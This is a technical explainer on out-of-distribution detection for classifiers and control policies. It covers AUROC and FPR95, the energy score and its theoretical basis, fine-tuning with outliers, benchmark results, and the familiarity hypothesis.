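# Energy, density and reconstruction scores for out-of-distribution detection, and how well they work in sequential control

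## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. The usual method gives each input a score, high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out the task for deep networks, along with a simple score and a set of tests. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the task.

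An image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs has no correct label for a photograph of an airplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classifier may still choose one of its two labels with high confidence if the photograph happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. The classifier can learn to separate the two animals without learning any feature that distinguishes both of them from airplanes.

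A robot that steers by camera follows a policy, a function that maps its observations to actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on the camera lens, which causes a systematic error across many readings, whereas a random glitch would spoil only one. The robot also works in a closed loop, meaning that its actions determine the inputs it receives next. If the smudge causes a wrong turn, the robot can end up somewhere the training runs never reached, and its next image is then unfamiliar because of both the smudge and the location. An early alarm would leave time for a fallback, such as parking an autonomous car at the side of the road.

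These two cases raise the subject's two main questions: what does each kind of score measure, and does it stay reliable when inputs arrive as a trajectory?

### New categories and changed appearance

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the reference has almost none. For example, photographs of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals. The definition applies to distributions, so a single odd picture is not enough to show that a distribution is OOD. A picture of a very unusual cat still comes from the distribution of cat pictures,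 which is why Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from the older problem of finding outliers.

An input can differ from the training data because it belongs to a new category (semantic shift) or because a familiar category looks different (covariate shift). In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) illustrate semantic shift with a vision system that encounters a bicycle but has no concept of one. Their example of covariate shift is the same system at night, when it knows the objects but may perform worse.

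A detector for a classifier is usually expected to flag only the new category, because a good classifier should still label a blurry dog correctly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes this as the mainstream view but makes an exception for models that nobody expects to transfer, such as many game-playing agents. For those, a detector should flag any change in the inputs. Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, usually has no class labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues classify anomalies by whether they change the environment's dynamics. Sensory anomalies change only what the agent observes, as the smudge does. Semantic anomalies, which in the classifier literature are new classes, here are changes to the dynamics, for instance to the strength of gravity.

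Detectors meant to flag new categories also respond to changes in appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the leading detectors of the time relied heavily on appearance and could easily reject familiar categories shown in an unfamiliar style. It also reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detected changes in appearance almost perfectly. A detector may therefore do well on a benchmark more because the images differ in texture or source than because it recognizes that the category is new.

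Benchmarks also sort novel inputs into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which plainly do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use two near-OOD sets: CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes from the same source, and Tiny ImageNet, from which they removed 1,203 images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. Their far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. For ImageNet, they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on each, because its thousand classes were too varied to draw the line by meaning. This is a little circular, since it makes the far-OOD sets easier by construction. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the grouping unchanged.

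Inputs that are further in meaning from the training data are not always easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a simple confidence score ranked familiar images above novel ones 88% of the time for near-OOD inputs and 91% for far-OOD inputs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, far-OOD inputs were slightly harder to detect, at 78% compared with 80% for near-OOD inputs.

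### From a score to a decision

A familiarity score is a number $S(x)$, computed from an input $x$, that should be high for in-distribution inputs and low for OOD ones. The detector accepts the input if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, and otherwise flags it as OOD. To set the threshold, an engineer scores in-distribution inputs held out from training and picks the value that, say, 95% of them reach. This step doesn't require OOD inputs, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what they will look like.

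The simplest score comes from the classifier itself. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw outputs, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog into probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. An image of an airplane also gets cat and dog probabilities that add up to one, because the classifier has no output for "neither".

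Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, as a familiarity score. Most later work uses it as a baseline. The probability itself is a poor measure of confidence. Given images of random noise, their classifier of handwritten digits assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. The score still separated digits from noise fairly well, with a randomly chosen digit image outscoring a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. It did much worse on novel inputs that resembled the training data. When they trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text, a randomly chosen newspaper word outscored one from a tweet 80% of the time, but outscored one from a weblog, which is closer in style to a newspaper, only 61% of the time.

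Softmax outputs describe which label is likely given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, whereas a probability density $p(x)$ describes the inputs themselves. The density is high where inputs are common, low where they are rare, and integrates to one over all possible inputs. A generative model can estimate $p(x)$ from the training data without labels, and the logarithm of that estimate can serve as $S(x)$. The score can also come from energy, which combines all the logits into one number, or from reconstruction error, which is the distance between an input and the copy that a model trained on normal data makes of it. Low values of both indicate familiar inputs, so both need a minus sign to fit the rule above.

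### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Most papers report a detector's performance as AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

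Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same ten images, five familiar and five novel. The scores are invented.

| Detector | Five in-distribution scores | Five OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.92 | 40% |
| B | 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 | 7, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.92 | 20% |

The AUROC here is the fraction of the 25 pairs of one familiar and one novel image in which the familiar image scores higher. In detector A, the familiar images at 9, 8, 7 and 6 each score higher than all five novel images, which gives 20 pairs. The familiar image at 3 scores higher than only the novel images at 2, 1 and 0, which adds 3 more. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. Detector B also gets two pairs wrong, because its novel image at 7 scores higher than the familiar ones at 6 and 5, so its AUROC is also 0.92.

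FPR95 is the share of novel images accepted at the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the familiar images. With only five familiar images, that threshold has to accept all five. For detector A the threshold is 3, which also accepts the novel images scoring 5 and 4, so FPR95 is 40%. For detector B it is 5, which accepts only the novel image scoring 7, so FPR95 is 20%. One familiar image with a low score can therefore raise FPR95 sharply while barely changing AUROC.

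Both numbers depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. If we replace each of A's scores $s$ by $e^s$, 3 becomes about 20 and 5 becomes about 148, but each image that outscored another still does, so the 23 wins remain. The threshold moves from 3 to $e^3$ and admits the same images. The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves this and also the converse, that if two scores have equal AUROC for every pair of in- and out-distributions, then one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

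A density and its logarithm rank inputs in the same order, so they are the same detector even though their values differ. The largest logit and the largest softmax probability can rank inputs differently. For example, an input with logits 4 and 1 has a higher top logit than one with logits 3 and −3, but a lower top probability (0.95 against 0.998). They are therefore different detectors, and no order-preserving rescaling can turn one into the other.

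FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and papers that report it may not be comparable because its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, treated in-distribution inputs as positive, and the figures in the table follow that convention. Version 1.5 treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. On the ten invented scores, the version 1.5 convention reverses the ranking of A and B, giving A 20% and B 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

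### What the two numbers leave out

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that mismatch and a more practical problem. A benchmark can report AUROC separately for each novel dataset, but a deployed detector has one threshold for all inputs. They tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. ODIN wrongly accepted 4% of Tiny ImageNet images, 11% of images from LSUN, a scene collection, and 51% of house-number images, even though its AUROC for house numbers was 0.90.

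They also object that a ranking doesn't measure the gap between familiar and novel scores. If the lowest familiar score is 0.51 and the highest novel score is 0.50, AUROC is a perfect 1, but a slightly misplaced threshold could misclassify many inputs. They propose the area under the threshold curve, which averages both kinds of error over all thresholds and improves as the gap widens. Its drawback is that, unlike AUROC, it changes when someone rescales the scores.

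AUROC and FPR95 also don't account for how often novel inputs occur. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 are novel, and a detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches 8 of them. The same threshold rejects 5% of the 9,990 familiar inputs, about 500, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other, and they reported a second measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

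A good result with one classifier also does not reliably carry over to another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 classifiers that had the same architecture and training images but different training recipes, and no detector was best on all of them. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard recipe, and then fell slightly. An AUROC therefore describes a particular combination of detector, classifier and novel dataset.

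For a controller, AUROC's largest omission is time. It compares two inputs drawn independently, but consecutive camera frames in a run are nearly identical, so a smudge that causes a wrong score in one frame is likely to cause one in the next. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the alarm comes before the robot hits something. A threshold that rejects 5% of normal inputs is tolerable for a photo classifier, but it would produce ten false alarms on average in a normal run of 200 steps.

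## The energy score of a classifier

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An image with logits 10, 2 and 1 gets the same three probabilities as an image with logits 4, −4 and −5, because each logit is 6 lower for the second image. The maximum softmax probability therefore ranks the two images as equally familiar. The energy score also depends on how high the logits are. The first image has an energy of about −10 and the second about −4. Lower energy counts as more familiar, so the energy score ranks the first image as more familiar.

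*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed this score as a replacement for the softmax baseline. The score needs no retraining or extra data, only the logits that the classifier already computes. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to prefer it, that energy follows the probability density of the inputs. The score has since become a standard baseline, but the theoretical reason holds only in part.

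### From logits to energy

An energy-based model (EBM) is a function that assigns each input $x$ a single number $E(x)$, its energy. The Gibbs distribution turns energies into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x')/T}\,dx'$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive number that controls how sharply the density falls as energy rises. The partition function $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. With $T = 1$, taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, because the integral runs over every possible image. But a detector doesn't need $Z$, because it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs from low to high energy also ranks them from high to low density under the model.

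The same construction works for labels. Suppose each pair of an input and a label has an energy $E(x, y)$. For a fixed input, the probability of each label is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-E(x,j)/T}}$$

If we set $E(x, y) = -f_y(x)$, minus the logit for that label, this is exactly the softmax at $T = 1$. The Helmholtz free energy, a quantity from statistical physics, summarises the $K$ label energies in one number. It is the value $E(x)$ for which $e^{-E(x)/T}$ equals the denominator above. Solving for it gives the energy score:

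$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

For the logits 10, 2 and 1 at $T = 1$, the exponentials are about 22,026, 7.4 and 2.7. The logarithm of their sum is 10.0005, so the energy is −10.0005, nearly all of it from the largest logit. In general, $-E(x)$ is at least as large as the top logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Energy and the top logit are therefore similar detectors. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports average AUROCs of 0.900 for energy and 0.899 for the top logit on the same CIFAR-10 classifier.

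Most users leave the temperature at 1. Liu and colleagues tried values up to 1,000 and found that detection got worse. At very high temperatures the score approaches the average logit plus a constant, so the top logit has no more weight than the others.

Energy also has a simple relation to the softmax baseline. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the largest softmax probability is

$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$$

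In the opening example, the right-hand side is −10.0005 + 10 for the first image and −4.0005 + 4 for the second. Both equal −0.0005, so both images get a top probability of 0.9995. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and novel inputs. Liu and colleagues show this with two real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

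### What training does and doesn't fix

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already pointed out that any classifier can be read as an EBM. If the joint density of an input and a label is $e^{f_y(x)}/Z$, then summing over the labels gives $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, with $E(x)$ as defined above, so every classifier defines a density over images. The derivation does not show that this density resembles the one that produced the training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

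Ordinary training can't guarantee this. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Suppose we add the same amount $c(x)$ to all $K$ logits, where $c$ can be any function of the input. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{c(x)}$, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the energy changes from $E(x)$ to $E(x) - c(x)$. So for any classifier, there is another with the same predictions, the same loss on every example, and any energies we choose.

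For example, adding $c(x) = 2E(x)$ to every logit turns each energy into its negative. The logits 10, 2 and 1 become roughly −10, −18 and −19, with an energy of about 10. The logits 4, −4 and −5 become roughly −4, −12 and −13, with an energy of about 4. The probabilities are unchanged, but the second image now ranks as more familiar. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would fall to 0.08. Grathwohl and colleagues describe this as an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits, and they used it by training the classifier to model $p(x)$ as well as the labels.

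A real network can easily produce some functions $c(x)$, though not every possible one. Its last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits of an input equally. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this particular freedom because it favours class weights that average to zero. The penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so this choice is unrelated to how common an input is.

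Liu and colleagues' case for alignment rests on how training proceeds. They rewrite the loss for one example in terms of energies, which at $T = 1$ gives

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = E(x, y) - E(x)$$

Lowering the first term lowers the energy of the correct label. The second term has the opposite effect, since raising the free energy also reduces the loss. They argue that the first effect is stronger because the correct label dominates the free energy.

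We can check this by following one small training step. The step raises the correct label's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability, so the changes add up to zero. The effect on $-E(x)$ is then proportional to

$$p_y - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2$$

If the correct label already has the highest probability, this is positive and the energy falls, unless all the labels with nonzero probability are tied, in which case it is zero. For example, a classifier might give an image logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. If the image shows a cat, the step raises the cat logit, which contributes most of the sum, and lowers the dog logit, which contributes little, so the energy falls. If the image shows a dog, the step lowers the cat logit and the energy rises. The argument therefore works for training images that the classifier already gets right.

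Even then, the calculation treats the step as changing only one image's logits. In a network, all images share the same weights, so a step that lowers the energy of a training image may lower the energy of a novel image just as much. How much the step lowers the energy also depends on how wrong the classifier still is, not on how common that kind of image is. A rare image that is easy to classify can end up with a lower energy than a common but ambiguous one. The argument gives a reason to expect low energies on training images, but it falls well short of proving that energy tracks density.

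Their own experiments also make density an unlikely explanation for the score's success. They compared the energy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with the density from Grathwohl and colleagues' model, which had been trained to fit $p(x)$. The ordinary classifier's energy had the higher AUROC on house numbers (0.91 against 0.67), CIFAR-100 (0.87 against 0.67) and celebrity faces (0.78 against 0.75). The two networks differ in other ways that could affect the results, but if energy worked because it reflected density, we would expect the model trained for density to do better. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* suggests that energy works because it responds to the size of the network's feature vector.

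### The results of 2020 and a later retest

Liu and colleagues tested the score on a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The novel inputs came from six datasets: textures, house numbers (SVHN), and four sets of scene images (Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN). Replacing the softmax score with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The largest gain was on resized LSUN images, where FPR95 fell from 52.15% to 27.58%.

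Average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919. It fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers, although FPR95 improved on both. With energy, fewer texture images passed FPR95's lenient threshold, but more of them scored higher than typical CIFAR-10 images.

On CIFAR-100, energy's gain over softmax was smaller, and the Mahalanobis score did better than both. That score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary. Its average FPR95 was 54%, compared with 74% for energy and 80% for softmax. Unlike energy, it has settings to tune, sometimes with extra data.

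Wu and colleagues later compared the same two scores on a different network, a ResNet-18. For novel images, they kept textures, house numbers and Places365 and added handwritten digits, Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset.

| Classifier | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 0.755 | 0.796 |
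| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37.2% | 48.2% | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.4% | 56.3% | 0.786 | 0.802 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, energy's FPR95 was 11 points worse than softmax's. The change in novel images can't fully explain this, because energy was also worse on the three datasets that both tests share. On Places365, for instance, softmax had an FPR95 of 42% and energy 55%, whereas Liu and colleagues found 59% for softmax and 40% for energy. Wu and colleagues followed OpenOOD version 1.5, whose different FPR95 convention may explain part of the reversal. The convention doesn't affect AUROC, where energy is ahead in all four rows, though by only 0.002 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

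In the retest, the energy score's AUROC on the near-OOD sets was within one point of the softmax score's for both classifiers. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, it was 3 to 4 points higher on handwritten digits and house numbers, which are both far-OOD.

### Fine-tuning with outliers

If cross-entropy doesn't determine the energy, another loss can. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers with an extra term that acts on the energy directly. It uses a second collection of images, the outliers, which need no labels but should lie outside the training classes:

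$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\; E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

The first average runs over training images and the second over outliers. Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows with the square of the distance on the other. A training image is penalized when its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier when its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The full loss is cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the sum of the two averages. Unlike cross-entropy alone, this loss changes when $c(x)$ is added to all the logits.

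$m_{\text{in}}$ has to be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$ for the loss to open a gap between the energies of training images and outliers. The paper's main text lists candidate values of −7 to −3 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −27 to −15 for $m_{\text{out}}$, which would let both kinds of image have any energy between the two margins without penalty. The appendix gives the best values for CIFAR-10 as −23 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −5 for $m_{\text{out}}$, so the ranges in the main text appear to be swapped. With the appendix values, a training image at −11.19 is 11.81 above its margin and incurs a penalty of about 139, while an outlier at −7.11 is 2.11 below its margin and incurs a penalty of about 4.5.

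They also tried a single hinge on the difference between the two energies, but kept two separate margins because the energies themselves kept drifting even after the difference became stable. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors for plant-disease classifiers, uses the same two-margin loss but sets $m_{\text{in}}$ to the original classifier's median energy on familiar validation images and $m_{\text{out}}$ to its median on novel ones. About half of each group therefore starts on the wrong side of its margin.

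The main competing method in 2020 was Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had published the year before. It also uses outliers in training, but it trains the classifier to assign them equal probability across all classes, then uses the maximum softmax probability as the score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both methods for ten epochs with the same outliers, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images. On CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.55% and 58.10%. Classification error stayed within about half a percentage point of the original. They fine-tuned each model only once, so the results don't show how much the figures vary between runs.

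Wu and colleagues object that this loss has no sound basis in density. $Z$ is constant for a fixed classifier, so a detector can ignore it, but fine-tuning changes the classifier and therefore $Z$. If fine-tuning lowered the energy of every possible input by 1, $Z$ would grow by a factor of $e$ and no input would become more probable. They estimated $Z$ during fine-tuning and found that it fluctuated a lot. Their alternative loss depends only on differences between energies, in which $Z$ cancels. Their outliers were altered training images, for example images that had been rotated, blurred or cut into rearranged pieces. With the same outliers, the new loss gave almost the same results as the squared hinges on CIFAR-10 but raised average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.833 to 0.880.

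### What a fine-tuned energy measures

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the squared-hinge loss leads to if training succeeds perfectly. Write $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ for the probability that an image $x$ came from the training data, given that it came from either the training data or the chosen outliers. Their theorem gives the optimal energy as

$$E^*(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

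The proof uses the same shift that made the energy of an ordinary classifier arbitrary. Adding a constant to all the logits of an image changes its energy without changing its class probabilities. The classifier can therefore reach the best possible cross-entropy first, and a shift can then give each image whatever energy suits the other term. For a single image, that leaves the problem of minimising

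$$p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big)(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

over energies between the two margins. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average in the theorem. With margins of −23 and −5, an image that almost certainly came from the training data gets an energy near −23, one that is equally likely to have come from either source gets −14, and a clear outlier gets a value near −5.

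Since $m_{\text{in}}$ is lower than $m_{\text{out}}$, energy falls steadily as $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ rises. This energy therefore ranks images in the same order as a binary classifier trained to separate the training data from the outliers, so the two have the same AUROC on any test. Both depend on the ratio of the training data's density to the outliers' density. An image that is very rare in the training data can still get a low energy if it is even rarer among the outliers.

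This ranking is the best possible if the novel inputs in deployment resemble the outliers used for training, but the theorem does not guarantee this for other novel inputs. Where neither source has any images, the training data do not constrain the ratio, so the energy depends on how the network generalises.

Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, a large photo collection, as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared the fine-tuned energy with the softmax score of a plain classifier. FPR95 fell from 48% to 10% on house numbers, from 50% to zero on classroom scenes, and from 76% to 0.15% on celebrity faces. On CIFAR-100, however, FPR95 rose from 60% to 66%, and AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.77. In the reverse test, with a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs, FPR95 rose from 81% to 93%. One plausible reason is that the two CIFAR datasets come from the same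 source. A network that learns to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages by image quality or style would then score CIFAR-100 images as familiar. A binary classifier that shared its network with the CIFAR-10 classifier had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.68 on CIFAR-100.

Outlier Exposure did better on that test, with an AUROC of 0.90. Its optimal score combines $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ with how confidently the classifier assigns the image to one of its classes. A CIFAR-100 image with a high $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ may still not look much like any one of the ten classes, which lowers its score.

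Class confidence works less well as an outlier score when familiar inputs are themselves ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same everywhere, so the classifier should give every country equal probability for a photo of that side. If the outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure also trains the classifier to give equal probabilities for those, so its score is the same for both. A binary classifier separates coins from chips easily, and so would an optimal fine-tuned energy.

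Results therefore depend heavily on how closely the training outliers resemble the inputs a deployed system will meet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that Outlier Exposure was nearly perfect on the standard small benchmarks but performed poorly on larger ones. The study attributes most of the earlier success to overlap between the training outliers and the novel test images, measured by their distance in feature space. Choosing outliers that cover the range of changes an ImageNet classifier might face also proved hard. The same caution applies to the 3.32% that Liu and colleagues reported. The creators of their outlier dataset have since withdrawn it because other researchers found offensive images in it.

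### Where the score stands on ImageNet

Benchmarks have since moved from CIFAR to ImageNet, where the classifier has a thousand classes. On ImageNet, the energy score does well on far-OOD images without fine-tuning if the network is convolutional. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-50 on three far-OOD sets: species photographs (iNaturalist), textures, and varied objects (OpenImage-O). Energy averaged an AUROC of 0.895, equal to ODIN, the refinement of the softmax baseline, and higher than the plain softmax score's 0.852.

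The result doesn't hold for every network. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, energy's average AUROC on the same three sets was only 0.790. This fits the finding by Krumpl and colleagues that no detector was best on all the classifiers they tested.

Energy is much weaker on near-OOD images. For the ResNet-50, its average AUROC was 0.759 on SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets of images from categories outside ImageNet's thousand classes. *RankOOD* (2025) compares energy with the softmax score on the same five novel datasets in a different setup. Energy's FPR95 was worse on near-OOD images, at 60% compared with 55% for softmax, and was about 35% for both scores on far-OOD images.

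The energy score remains relatively weak on textures. In Liu and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 test, it reached an AUROC of only 0.852 on textures, compared with 0.973 for the Mahalanobis score. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score was still slightly better than energy on textures (0.898 compared with 0.887), even though it was far worse on species photographs (0.637 compared with 0.906). *GOOD* (2025) reports the same pattern with a hundred ImageNet classes. Distance to the nearest training images in feature space separated textures better, while energy was better on species photographs and on two sets of scenes. Scores based on how features are arranged and scores based on the size of the logits evidently miss different inputs.

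Several of energy's current competitors are modified versions of it. ReAct limits unusually large activations inside the network, ASH removes most activations, SCALE rescales them, and DICE drops some of the last layer's weights. All four then compute an energy or a similar score from the new logits. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) instead subtract each class's average logit before computing the energy. They point out that some classes generally get higher logits than others on familiar images, whatever the image shows, which makes energies hard to compare. The subtraction removes a fixed offset for each class, but it can't remove a shift $c(x)$ that varies from image to image, so the energy is still undetermined in the sense described earlier.

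Gursoy and Mansard combine this corrected energy with two other signals. One measures how small a change to the features would make the top class hard to separate from the next most likely classes. The other measures how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. They tested the combination on two convolutional networks and two transformers, using images altered slightly to fool the classifier. On each network, it had a higher average AUROC than all 15 existing detectors. Several strong detectors were close to chance on at least one network, and different ones failed on different networks. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the test doesn't show how well the combination would work against attacks that also target the detector. On ordinary benchmarks, Gursoy and Mansard claim only that it is competitive.

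Another group of competing methods uses vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. NegLabel adds a second list, of names for things outside the training classes, and scores an image by the first list's share of its total similarity to all the names. This amounts to comparing two energies, one for each list. Anything that raises an image's similarity to all names equally cancels out, so NegLabel avoids the problem of arbitrary shifts. But it depends on a good choice of outside names, much as fine-tuning depends on a good choice of outliers.

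Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder near-OOD test from 655 mislabelled images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because these images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences in source or style. They tested 21 detectors, including energy, on eight ImageNet classifiers. Variants of the Mahalanobis score came first on six of the eight, though the reported leads over the runner-up were only 2 to 3 points of FPR95. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of classifier and detector also accepted more than half of the novel ones.

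## Why logit scores measure familiar features, and what they miss

A classifier's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the previous layer produces. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that this explains both why logit scores work and where they fail. They hypothesize that a novel image scores low mainly because it lacks features that the network learned from the training classes, and that whatever is new in the image has little effect on the score.

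### From features to a score

Write $z_j$ for the activation of feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ for the weight that class $k$ gives it, and $b_k$ for a constant. The logit of class $k$ is then

$$f_k = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j + b_k$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes (cat, dog and bird) and three features (whiskers, floppy ears and feathers). Each class has a weight of 2 for its own feature and −1 for the other two, and the constants are zero. A photo of a cat activates the whisker feature at 4 and the others at 0, so the logits are 8, −4 and −4. A photo of an airplane activates the whisker feature at 0.5 and, because its wings look slightly like a bird's, the feather feature at 1. Its logits are 0, −1.5 and 1.5. The airplane's top logit is 1.5, compared with 8 for the cat, because the familiar features are weak. The network has no feature for engines or windows, so they don't affect the logits.

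Dietterich and Guyer state the hypothesis for the maximum logit, but it also applies to energy. The negative energy exceeds the top logit by at most $\log K$, so the energy must rise if the top logit drops by more than $\log K$. In the example, $\log K$ is 1.1 and the energy rises from −8.0 to −1.7.

The signs of the weights are meaningful here because Dietterich and Guyer started from small weights and used weight decay, which left each feature's weights adding up to almost zero across the classes. A positive weight therefore means the feature raises that class's logit relative to the others.

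### Evidence from activations and blurred objects

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as novel classes. On average, images from the known classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while novel images activated about 6. They also cite earlier studies in which novel images had feature vectors with a smaller norm, or length.

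However, the norm doesn't always shrink. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that PostMax, a successful detector, relies on novel images having larger norms than familiar ones. They find no consistent pattern across networks, or even across the classes of one network. A larger norm is still compatible with the hypothesis, because the extra activation may be in features that have little weight for the predicted class.

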